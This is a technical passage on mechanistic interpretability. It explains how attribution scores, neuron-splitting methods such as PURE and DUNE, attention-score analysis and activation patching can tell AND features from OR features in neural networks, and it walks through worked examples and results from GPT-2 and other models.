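Gradient-based attribution gives neither input of the saturating OR any credit when both are present, because a small change in either one has no effect. Removing one input has no effect either, so deletion-based methods also give zero. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this with DeepLIFT, which compares the unit's output with its output on a reference input, such as all zeros. The saturating OR's output rises from 0 on that reference to 1 when both inputs are present, and DeepLIFT gives each input half the credit.

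But DeepLIFT also gives each input of the AND unit half the credit, because that unit's output also rises from 0 to 1. Two other popular methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, also split the credit equally for both units. Correcting for saturation therefore makes an AND and an OR look identical when both conditions hold.

Interaction scores, which are assigned to pairs of inputs, can distinguish an AND from a saturating OR. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) recommends them because ordinary attributions give each input only one number. The interaction from the four-cell test is +1 for the AND and −1 for the saturating OR. Computing it requires running the unit with each condition missing, which takes more work than explaining one firing.

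Some ANDs produce the groups we'd expect from an OR. With inputs that vary in strength, a network might compute an AND as min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of the two. At (1, 0.6) a small increase in x₁ changes nothing, so gradient times activation gives all the credit to x₂, and at (0.6, 1) it gives all the credit to x₁. Over many firings, the attribution vectors fall into two groups with different contributors, even though the unit always needs both inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same problem with DeepLIFT's basic rule, and propose a second rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input half the credit here.

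Gradient times activation assigns zero credit to an absent feature, because its activation is zero. A unit with the rule (:// ∧ com ∧ not twitter) fires only when "twitter" is absent, so "twitter" gets no credit when the unit fires, however strongly its presence would suppress the unit.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 attribution methods on small networks trained to compute combinations of AND, OR and XOR. Some inputs were irrelevant to the correct answer, and a method failed on an example if it scored a needed input below an irrelevant one. Among networks that had learned their task perfectly, the best method, integrated gradients, failed on about 26% of examples, and the worst failed on 53%. Many methods did worse when the answer depended on every input than when one input was enough to determine it.

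These attribution scores trace an answer back through a whole network. Tracing back only one layer avoids some of the problems, because each input's contribution to a unit's weighted sum is exactly its weight times its activation.

### PURE and the dog-and-maze neuron

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates the meanings of neurons in ResNet image classifiers. It groups a neuron's examples by what made the neuron fire, whereas PRISM grouped them by topic. For each neuron, PURE takes the 100 images that activate it most and, for each image, uses gradient times activation to score every unit in the layer below. It then divides the resulting 100 attribution vectors into two groups with k-means.

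Each group serves as a "virtual neuron". The network doesn't change, but when a new image activates the neuron, the image's attribution vector shows which group the image is closest to. In the main example, one group contains shaggy dogs and the other contains mazes. Other neurons split into printed letters and orcas, or into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

To test PURE more widely, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron, then used CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers, to measure how similar the crops were. Crops should be more similar within a group than across groups. By this measure, PURE did better than an earlier method that groups images by the activations of the neuron's own layer. It did nearly as well as grouping the crops with DINOv2, a strong vision model that they used as an ideal.

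Activations did worse partly because they reflect everything in an image. One neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but the images that activate it also contain objects such as aeroplanes and boats. These objects change the activations in the layer but have little to do with why the neuron fired. Weighting each earlier unit by its effect on the neuron removes much of that irrelevant variation.

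Like PRISM, PURE fixes the number of groups in advance, at two. A neuron for chains therefore gets two groups, although it seems to have only one meaning. At least two other neurons also get two groups but seem to have three meanings. When Dreyer and colleagues grouped the crops by CLIP similarity instead, only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in one layer separated especially well. This suggests that only a minority of that layer's neurons are strongly polysemantic, judging by their top 100 images.

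CLIP's groupings can also be misleading. One neuron responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, which CLIP puts in separate groups. Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron detects triangular shapes. The attributions support this view because they don't separate the windmills from the dogs, so the apparent OR seems to have a single rule.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar comparison deliberately. If a channel (a group of neurons that detect the same thing at different places in an image) matters for two classes, it could be detecting something they share, or two unrelated things. The paper compares the average attribution vector for each class. Similar averages suggest a shared concept, and different ones suggest the channel is polysemantic.

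The same comparison would be a useful test of Cammarata's claim that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 detects a V shape. If the same earlier units made it fire on both cats and cars, that would be much better evidence of this than a list of V-shaped images.

### Letting the data choose the number of groups

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that every neuron has two meanings. They use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, ignores stray points and determines the number of groups itself. If it finds only one group, they leave the neuron unchanged. They also scale every attribution vector to the same length, so that the groups depend on which earlier units contributed rather than on how strongly the neuron fired.

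DUNE then turns the groups into real subunits by dividing up the neuron's weights. Suppose a neuron computes S + L + 0.2C, where S is an earlier unit for Socrates, L is one for Los Angeles, and C contributes a little to both groups. DUNE would replace the neuron with two subunits, S + 0.1C and L + 0.1C. The subunits always add up to the original neuron, so the network's behaviour doesn't change, whereas an SAE usually loses some information.

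The main experiment used the 768 neurons in one layer of DINOv2. On a scale of 0 to 100, the similarity of a unit's most activating images rose from 36 for the original neurons to 65 for the subunits. Bağcı and colleagues also described each unit with a single concept and used that description to predict the unit's activation on new images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose from 0.10 to 0.34, the highest of any method they tested. That correlation is still low, so most subunits probably do more than their one-concept descriptions cover.

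Splitting each neuron's weights at random did much worse, so the improvement doesn't come merely from having more units. The choice of clustering algorithm seems less important. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means made the results worse on two measures and slightly better on a third.

The number of groups still depends on the settings. On the same DINOv2 layer, one configuration produced about four subunits per neuron on average and another about eight, so we can't read either number as a count of rules. In the first configuration, 673 neurons (88% of the layer) split into at least two subunits. This is a much larger share than the few hundred out of 2,048 that Dreyer and colleagues found, but the networks, methods and thresholds all differ.

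DUNE splits a neuron's weighted sum before any ReLU, so a subunit shows which inputs tend to contribute together, but not whether all of them are needed. A single HDBSCAN group is consistent with an AND feature, but also with a unit that has one condition or an additive unit whose inputs usually occur together.

Results for language models are more mixed. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, DUNE's subunits did best on a test of predicting how strongly a unit fires, but some SAEs and transcoders did better on three other interpretability tests. DUNE does not yet work on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words.

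### Variants can look like separate rules

Groups of attribution vectors, like clusters of examples, may only separate variants of one category. For example, a unit might fire on "speaks" when the text has mentioned Toronto or Vancouver. If its attributions are listed in the order Toronto, Vancouver, speaks, the two kinds of firing give the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A clustering algorithm could easily put these in separate groups.

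The shared credit for "speaks" suggests that the groups are related. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with 0 for Socrates and Los Angeles, and 1 for an AND whose contributors are identical each time. But a low similarity doesn't prove that two disjuncts are unrelated. The dog-head unit in InceptionV1 takes input from separate groups of units for left-facing and right-facing heads, so its attributions one layer back could barely overlap between the two.

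Dreyer and colleagues found something like this in practice. For one neuron, pictures of lacewings had such similar attributions that they formed a group of their own, and the same was true of pictures of buckeyes for another neuron. In both cases the groups differed from those found using CLIP. Images of one species share many earlier features, so a neuron with a broader meaning could easily have a group for each common species.

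The results also depend on how many layers back the attributions go. If an earlier unit already detects Canadian cities in general, attributions one layer back go to that unit every time, and the two groups become one. This can also hide a real OR. If an earlier neuron fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, any unit that takes input from it has the same contributor in both kinds of passage. Going back further would separate the two subjects, but it would also split the Canadian cities by name and bring back the problems with saturation and min(x₁, x₂), which arise when attributions pass through several layers.

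### Rules for attention features

An attention head weights its inputs before adding them up. At each word, it gives every word so far a share of its attention and copies information from those words in proportion. The shares add up to 1. Each share depends on how well the query, which comes from the current word, matches the key, which comes from the word receiving the share.

Friedman and colleagues used this structure to extract rules for latents of SAEs trained on the output of individual attention heads in GPT-2 small. They work with two scores, both calculated from the weights:

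- The value score of a feature at an earlier word is how much it would raise the latent if the head attended to that word.
- The attention score of a pair of features is how strongly the feature at the current word directs the head's attention to the feature at the earlier word.

The latent's activation is then roughly

ReLU(Σ attention to each word × activation of each feature there × its value score)

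where the sum runs over every word so far and every feature at that word. If both scores are positive for some pair, Friedman and colleagues write the pair as a skip-gram rule, a pattern of two words with a gap between them. This is an AND, because the current word has to direct the head to the right place and the earlier word has to contain something worth copying.

For the latent that fires on "then" after "If", the feature for "If" has the highest value score, 0.139. Its attention score is 0.132 with "then", 0.089 with "Then" and 0.088 with "you". The earlier word with the next-highest value score is "Both", at 0.108, but its attention scores are all below 0.08. The pair "If" and "then" therefore scores clearly higher than the others, though the full description is an OR of all the retained pairs.

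The SAE for the head's input has 24,576 features, which form about 600 million pairs, too many to check one by one. Friedman and colleagues first choose the 100 features with the highest value scores, and for each of those, the 100 current-word features with the highest attention scores. They then rank the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by using gradients to estimate each pair's effect on a small set of texts.

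They tested the rules by using them to predict whether a latent was active at a particular word. They measured precision, the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall, the share of real firings that the rules predicted. They report both only as curves, which show that recall improves as they add pairs. Ranking by gradient reaches higher recall with fewer pairs, but at lower precision. Across all layers, most latents need about 100 rules, but latents in higher layers need more and have less accurate descriptions.

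The test was fairly easy, however. The positive examples were the places where a latent fired most strongly, and the negative examples were random places in the text where it did not fire. Few random places contain the word "then", so a rule requiring only "then" would probably do nearly as well as "If … then". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that near misses are rare in their sample, which favours recall over precision. The accuracy of the rules is therefore weak evidence that these latents need both conditions. The weights are better evidence, since the head has nothing relevant to copy without the earlier word.

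### Absence and counting

The weights can also reveal conditions that attributions miss. In the latent for web addresses, the feature for "twitter" has a higher attention score with "com" than the feature for "://" does (0.097 versus 0.079), but a lower value score (−0.007 versus 0.119). The word "twitter" therefore suppresses the latent mainly by drawing attention away from "://".

Suppose the head gives "://" a weight of 3 and the rest of the text a total weight of 1, before converting the weights into shares. The share for "://" is then 3/4. If "twitter" also appears and gets a weight of 8, the share for "://" falls to 3/12, or 1/4, which may be too little to make the latent fire.

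Friedman and colleagues looked for such distractors by taking the highest-scoring pair for each latent. They checked whether any other feature attracted more attention from the same current word and had a negative value score. They report different figures for how often this happens. For the first layer, they give over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Elsewhere, they say that a majority of features have a distractor. Their layer-by-layer chart shows the share rising in higher layers, which could explain the majority figure but not the difference between the two first-layer figures.

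These estimates are all rough, because the check considers only one pair per latent and counts a distractor even if its value score is barely below zero. But the effect does appear in text. Between 5% and 25% of examples that match a rule also contain its distractor, and the latents fire more weakly on them. Friedman and colleagues also tested first-layer latents by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of matching texts, and found that activations weakened as they added more copies.

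A few latents seem to count mentions of a word. For example, one in the first layer tends to fire more strongly when "games" appears several times. Attention can produce this without a dedicated counting mechanism. If each "games" gets a weight of 1 and the rest of the text gets a total of 4, one mention receives 1/5 of the attention, two receive 2/6 and three receive 3/7. A unit with a threshold of 0.4 would then fire only when there are at least three mentions. This rule can be written as an OR over every possible set of three positions, but "at least three mentions" is a much better description.

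### Frozen attention makes an AND look like one cause

Many attribution methods treat the attention pattern as fixed. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) does this to divide a latent's activation exactly among the words a head reads from. When the attention weights are constant, the latent's input is a weighted sum of what each word contributes. Dunefsky and colleagues also treat the attention pattern as fixed when they trace transcoder latents through a head.

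With attention frozen, the method no longer explains why the head attended where it did. Let q be 1 if the current word is "then", let k be 1 if "If" came earlier, and suppose a head outputs their product, qk. When both are 1, gradient times activation gives each a credit of 1, as it should for an AND. If we freeze the attention, q becomes a constant and k gets all the credit. Friedman and colleagues' examples for the "If … then" latent show the same pattern, with the attribution highlighting "If" even though the latent fires on "then".

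More examples don't solve this, because every firing has the same contributor, "If". The vectors therefore form one group, and the latent looks like a detector for a single word. A researcher could guess from where it fires that "then" matters too, but the attributions alone don't show it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a more puzzling case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". The first answer depended on a feature for plausible properties of things, and the second on a feature for statements that don't fit together. With attention frozen, both features got strong inputs from the word "banana". The inputs differed slightly, but not in a way that explained why the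 answers differed.

One set of heads carried the information by attending from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. The condition in each case therefore combined "banana" with the colour.

### Recovering the missing condition

Kamath and colleagues found this with a method they call QK attribution, after "query" and "key". Before a head converts its scores into shares of attention, the score between two words is

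score = Σ qᵢ kⱼ Mᵢⱼ + bias terms + error

where qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current word, kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the word it might attend to, and Mᵢⱼ comes from the head's weights. (The error is whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct.) Each term in the sum is zero unless both features are active, so a large positive term is evidence of an AND between them.

In the heads that respond when things fit together, the term for "yellow" and "banana" was positive and the term for "red" and "banana" was negative. The signs were reversed in the other heads. To check this, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one only in these heads' queries. The first heads then attended less to "banana", the others attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

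One attention score can combine several ANDs. Given a text about visiting Aunt Mary Sue that ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". The heads responsible attend to the earlier "Sue" partly because the current word is "Mary" and "Sue" came after "Mary". A separate reason is that features for the names of aunts and uncles are active at both the current "Mary" and the earlier "Sue". Kamath and colleagues saw no strong terms that combined a feature from one pair with a feature from the other. The score is therefore close to an OR of two ANDs, except that the contributions of the two pairs add up, as in ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and both may be needed for the head to attend strongly enough.

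Bias terms depend on only one condition. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to words with a "correct answer" feature even without a contribution from the query, though they attended more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Treating that context as necessary would therefore make the rule look more conjunctive than it is.

QK attributions cover one prompt at a time, so they don't show all the other feature pairs that would draw a head's attention to the same place. Friedman and colleagues' rules cover every input, but they describe each word by a single feature and can miss cases where several interactions add up or cancel.

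QK attributions also don't fully explain how much attention a word gets, because that depends on the other words' scores too. A head may give "://" little attention because its own score is low, or because "twitter" has a higher one. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the score for every word, but they have no automatic way to find the words that matter by drawing attention away, so they still have to look for conditions like "not twitter" by hand.

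## What patching experiments show about AND and OR

Activation patching goes further than attribution because it changes an earlier unit and reruns the network to see the effect. A researcher saves some activations from a run on one prompt and copies them into a run on a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model handle the landmark, because only those parts push the answer towards "Paris".

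Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted". Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to test which ones the behaviour depends on. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to test which ones restore the behaviour.

### Deriving the results from truth tables

Suppose a unit C takes input from A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The last three columns give C's output for three kinds of unit:

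| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with B noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with B denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the AND, noising either input takes the output from 1 to 0, while denoising either input leaves it at 0. For the OR, noising one input changes nothing, because the other is still on, but denoising one input takes the output from 0 to 1. Noising therefore reveals the inputs of an AND, denoising reveals the inputs of an OR, and both reveal the inputs of an additive unit. (Heimersheim and Nanda reach the same conclusions for AND and OR, though they twice write "denoising" for "noising" in their paragraph on the OR circuit.)

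Noising A and denoising B give C the same inputs, 0 from A and 1 from B. With two inputs, the methods differ only in whether the researcher compares the result with the clean run or the corrupted one. Together the six runs cover all four cells of the test, but the researcher creates the missing cells inside the network and doesn't have to find text for them. With more than two inputs, the two methods give C different inputs. For example, noising one of ten inputs leaves nine on, while denoising one leaves nine off.

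### The Nobel Peace Prize circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda work through an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and makes "Prize" more likely. Nothing else in the model matters. If the corrupted prompts are random words, patching gives these results:

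| Patched component | Does noising it remove "Prize"? | Does denoising it restore "Prize"? |
|---|---|---|
| Input "Nobel" | Yes | No |
| Input "Peace" | Yes | No |
| Output of the head | Yes | No |
| Output of the neuron | Yes | Yes |

The head's output and the word "Peace" are the two inputs of an AND, so restoring only one of them isn't enough. Restoring the neuron's output works because that output was computed in the clean run, where both words were present. This shows that the neuron is sufficient to produce "Prize", but not how many conditions must be met to activate it.

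Path patching is a finer method that changes only the signal between two chosen components. Denoising the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore "Prize". Keeping "Prize" while noising everything else requires leaving those two paths clean, as well as the path from the head to the neuron. So denoising a cross-section of the circuit can be enough to restore the output, but preserving the output under noising requires keeping the whole circuit clean.

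The result also depends on the corrupted prompt. If it replaces only the first word, giving "X Peace", both runs contain "Peace", so noising that word has no effect, and denoising the head alone restores "Prize". A researcher who used only such prompts would conclude that the neuron detects only "Nobel". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also using prompts of the form "Nobel Y", which show that the neuron depends on the second word too.

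### Sorting connections in GPT-2 small

Most programs that search for circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss parts of ORs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced a program called ACDC. ACDC goes through a network's connections, or edges, and removes each one that makes little difference. On a toy saturating OR, it kept only one of the two inputs, because removing the first changed nothing but left the unit dependent on the second. A method based on gradients found neither input, because gradient times activation gives both zero credit.

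Chen and colleagues propose running each search in both directions and labelling edges by which direction finds them:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

To build a complete circuit, they combine the effects of noising and denoising each edge. In ACDC, for example, they add the two effects and keep the edge if the total exceeds a threshold. They also adapt EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, and EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep.

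They tested all three programs on GPT-2 small with three tasks. The best known is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other two, the model chooses a later year for the end of a war or chooses between "themselves" and "herself".

To check the labels on IOI, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They repeated this 30 times for each component. For AND edges, removing two shifted the predictions about as much as removing one, which is expected if one missing input already disables the unit. For ADDER edges, removing two shifted them much more. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is weaker evidence because noising had already failed to detect these edges.

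Patching experiments can test whether a circuit is faithful, meaning it can do the task when the rest of the network is corrupted, and whether it is complete, meaning that removing it from the network ruins the task. A circuit needs only one edge of an OR to be faithful, but it needs both to be complete, because either edge keeps working after the other is removed. With an AND, a circuit needs every edge to be faithful but only one to be complete, because removing any one edge disables the AND.

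The results mostly followed this reasoning:

- **Completeness.** Removing a combined circuit hurt the model more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges. The gap was largest for EAP, which misses both edges of an OR.
- **Faithfulness.** Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits overall, and both were better than denoising circuits, which lack parts of ANDs. With EAP, the combined circuits were clearly better.
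- **Variation between runs.** Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined method reduced this number by about 22 with ACDC, 5 with EAP and 90 with EdgePruning. These are reductions, so they don't show how much variation remained.

The variation may drop because part of it came from an arbitrary choice between the two edges of an OR. In ACDC this choice depends on the search order, and in EdgePruning it depends on the starting values.

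### Problems with the labels

Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical, because the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than existing ones. Their derivations also assume that the unit feeds directly into the output, since gates in between would obscure its effect.

The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If noising keeps 100 edges and denoising keeps 60, at least 40 edges will count as AND edges, whatever they really are. Chen and colleagues tested this by fixing the noising circuit at 100 edges and varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Many ADDER edges were labeled AND when the denoising circuit was much smaller and OR when it was much larger. The researchers therefore use circuits of similar size.

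Using circuits of similar size avoids the worst errors but introduces a bias. If the two circuits have the same number of edges, subtracting each from the other always leaves equal numbers of AND and OR edges, even in a network with no ORs. The proportions of edge types in the combined circuits also vary with the program. ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of the three types, while EAP and EdgePruning find far fewer OR edges. These results therefore don't reliably show how common ORs are in GPT-2.

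Some units don't fit any of the three labels. One is the earlier unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1), which fires when any two of its four conditions hold. If all four are on in the clean run, noising one lowers the output from 3 to 2, while denoising one leaves it at 0. All four edges could therefore get the AND label, although the unit doesn't need any particular one of them.

### Backup routes

The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found are mostly the backup paths described earlier. For example, several induction heads in the IOI circuit feed one later head that discourages the model from repeating "John". Induction heads help the model continue repeated patterns. Each is itself the output of an AND gate, because it needs both a head that detects repeated words and a head that attends to the previous word.

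*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares redundant causes like these to two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, each is enough to break the bottle, so taking away either one changes nothing. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's is only a backup. Mueller noted that researchers at the time had found backups in language models but no clear case of two simultaneous causes that were each sufficient. When several causes share an effect, their contributions usually add up, and noising can detect each of these causes.

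Backups often compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that when an attention head stops working, its backup makes up for about 70% of the loss. Noising the head then still reveals about 30% of its effect, so the head looks less important than it is but is still detectable.

More recent evidence suggests that many different subnetworks can perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two subnetworks of GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each got every IOI example right with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges. Removing the first subnetwork from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, even though all but 96 of the second one's edges remained, so the two don't form a simple OR, in which either would be enough. Perhaps the second needs the 96 shared edges, or perhaps the rest of the model interferes with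 it.

Researchers can look for backup circuits by removing a circuit and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this test on circuits that track whether something is alive. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges almost eliminated the models' ability to do the task, and a second search found no strong replacement. This is good evidence against a hidden backup on those prompts.

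### One prompt usually shows one rule

In the truth table for OR, both inputs were assumed to be on in the clean run. That is reasonable for backup routes, but not for an OR feature with unrelated rules, such as "Socrates" and "Los Angeles", which seldom appear in the same text. In a passage about Socrates, the Los Angeles input is already off, so when a researcher noises the Socrates input, the unit stops firing and that input looks necessary.

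If the active rule has several conditions, the whole unit looks like an AND. Consider a unit with the formula (Nobel ∧ Peace) ∨ (Los ∧ Angeles), and suppose a researcher can patch an earlier feature for each of the four words. The corrupted prompt contains none of them. In the table, "stops" means that noising silences the unit, and "fires" means that denoising activates it:

| Patched features | Clean prompt "Nobel Peace": noising | Clean prompt "Nobel Peace": denoising | Clean prompt "Los Angeles": noising | Clean prompt "Los Angeles": denoising |
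|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel | stops | no change | no change | no change |
| Peace | stops | no change | no change | no change |
| Los | no change | no change | stops | no change |
| Angeles | no change | no change | stops | no change |
| Nobel and Peace | stops | fires | no change | no change |
| Los and Angeles | no change | no change | stops | fires |

The results for "Nobel Peace" are the same as a pure AND of the two words would give. Noising finds both words and denoising one word at a time finds neither, so Chen and colleagues' method would label both edges AND. Denoising usually helps find ORs, but it can only copy what the clean run contains, and the features for "Los" and "Angeles" are off on this prompt. More prompts about the Nobel Peace Prize would give the same result.

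When each rule has only one condition, the unit can instead be mistaken for a simple Socrates detector. On a passage about Socrates, noising the Socrates feature deactivates the unit, and denoising the feature activates it.

Even when a prompt contains both phrases, the researcher has to patch words in pairs to find the rules, because patching one word at a time has no effect. Noising "Nobel" does nothing, because "Los Angeles" is still enough, and denoising "Nobel" does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. The same holds for the other three words, so the unit appears to ignore its inputs in all eight single-word patches.

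### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

In this example, noising shows that "Nobel" is necessary within one rule. It would be a mistake to conclude that "Nobel" is necessary for the unit to fire, because the unit can also fire without it. Philosophers describe this kind of cause with the NESS account, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) summarises: a cause is a necessary element of a set that suffices for the outcome. "Nobel" qualifies because "Nobel" and "Peace" together suffice, but "Peace" alone does not.

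Heimersheim and Nanda similarly say that patching results hold only for the prompts tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out the limits more formally in *Position*. A successful patch supports the claim that changing a component changes the output on average over a set of prompts. It does not show that the component is the only route, that the model needs it, or that the result extends to other prompts. They recommend using both noising and denoising as a practical step towards stronger claims. For the unit above, however, even using both can't reveal a rule that is inactive in every prompt tested.

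Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could read roughly half of them as claiming more than the evidence supported. Some of this is due to vocabulary. For example, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component sufficient if swapping its activations between a singular and a plural sentence shifts the predicted verb towards the other form. The swap leaves everything else in the two sentences in place, so "sufficient" here means sufficient given the rest of the sentence.

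Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind such claims. They list three for patching: the chosen components cover all the causal routes, the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and the measurement captures the property of interest. An unseen disjunct violates the first, and a backup head can violate the second. None of the ten papers they examined had a section devoted to such assumptions, though the sample is small and they chose it by hand.

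### Testing across prompts

To expose an unrelated OR, a researcher has to carry the conditions found on one prompt over to others:

1. Collect texts on which the unit fires from a broad sample, including texts on which it fires weakly.
2. Use noising on one text to find the features that seem necessary, such as those for "Nobel" and "Peace".
3. Noise the same features on all the other texts, and keep the results for each text separate, since an average over mixed prompts can hide the difference.
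4. If the unit still fires on some texts, use noising to find what it needs there. Then copy those activations into a neutral prompt to see whether they are enough.

Step 3 is decisive. If the unit needs both features, noising them silences it on every text. If it is an OR, it keeps firing on passages about Los Angeles. A single firing on a text without the word "Nobel" would not settle the question, because a feature for "Nobel" could also be active when a text mentions the prize in other words. Noising the feature itself deals with that possibility.

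Step 4 follows Mueller's advice to activate components that are normally off as well as remove those that are on. This is risky because a patch can produce the right output through parts of the network that play no role in normal operation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes this problem and concludes that a successful patch does not necessarily recover the model's natural computation. A new rule is therefore more convincing if its conditions also occur together in real text that activates the unit.

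In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran similar tests on circuits for whole tasks. They made variants of four tasks by changing things like the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had two circuits that each worked on the other variant, 86 had only one that did, and 7 had none. In one task, the model has to recall which object is in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of one model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

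Failures in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a failure in only one direction could also mean that one variant needs everything the other needs plus something more, as when one AND has an extra condition.

The same component can respond to different signals on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces what makes attention heads attend where they do on individual prompts. In GPT-2, the IOI circuits clustered by the order of the names, and heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. Such a head is close to an OR feature, since each prompt shows only one of the ways to trigger it.

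But circuits that look different can compute the same thing. For *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of either common or rare tokens. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

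To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six models that used different components for these two rules, the circuits differed in their edges and in how well they worked on the other rule's prompts. A difference in edges alone is therefore weak evidence for an OR, and a failure to transfer between prompts is much stronger evidence.

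## How a wrong reading distorts a circuit

When a researcher misreads one unit, the mistake affects how they interpret the units around it. Treating an OR feature as one clean feature adds unnecessary paths to the circuit. Treating an AND feature as a set of separate triggers leaves out conditions the circuit needs.

### A path from fur to mazes

Take a unit like the dog-and-maze neuron that Dreyer and colleagues found, with some simple made-up numbers. One earlier unit detects fur and another detects the walls of a maze. Our unit adds them up, so it outputs 1 on dogs and 1 on mazes. It feeds two later units, one for "dog" and one for "maze", and sends them the same signal whichever rule made it fire. The later units therefore need other evidence to tell the cases apart. Suppose they get it from a snout detector and a detector for junctions between corridors:

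dog = ReLU(unit − 2 × junctions)

maze = ReLU(unit − 2 × snout)

On a picture of a dog, the maze unit's sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so it outputs 0, while the dog unit outputs 1. On a picture of a maze, the maze unit outputs 1 and the dog unit outputs 0.

Now suppose a researcher takes equal numbers of dog and maze pictures and averages the attribution for each connection, using gradient times activation. A later unit that doesn't fire has a gradient of zero, so nothing gets credit for it:

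| Connection | Dog pictures | Maze pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur → unit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Walls → unit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unit → dog | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unit → maze | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The averages contain a path from fur, through the unit, to "maze". No single picture has that path, because the link from fur to the unit appears only in pictures of dogs and the link from the unit to "maze" appears only in pictures of mazes.

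Still, the path is only partly a product of averaging. On a dog picture, the unit adds 1 to the maze unit's sum, which has no visible effect only because the snout detector subtracts 2. A patching experiment could even seem to confirm the path. If a researcher switches on the fur detector in a picture of a maze, which has no snout, the unit's output rises from 1 to 2, and so does the maze unit's. The connection from fur to "maze" is interference, meaning it is part of the network's arithmetic but does nothing useful.

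The averages also depend on the mix of pictures. With nine dogs for every maze, the two dog connections average 0.9 and the two maze connections average 0.1. If the researcher keeps only connections above 0.2, the maze rule disappears and the unit looks like a dog detector. That label would work perfectly on a collection of pet photos, but on a puzzle book with 200 mazes and no dogs, it would predict no firings and miss all 200.

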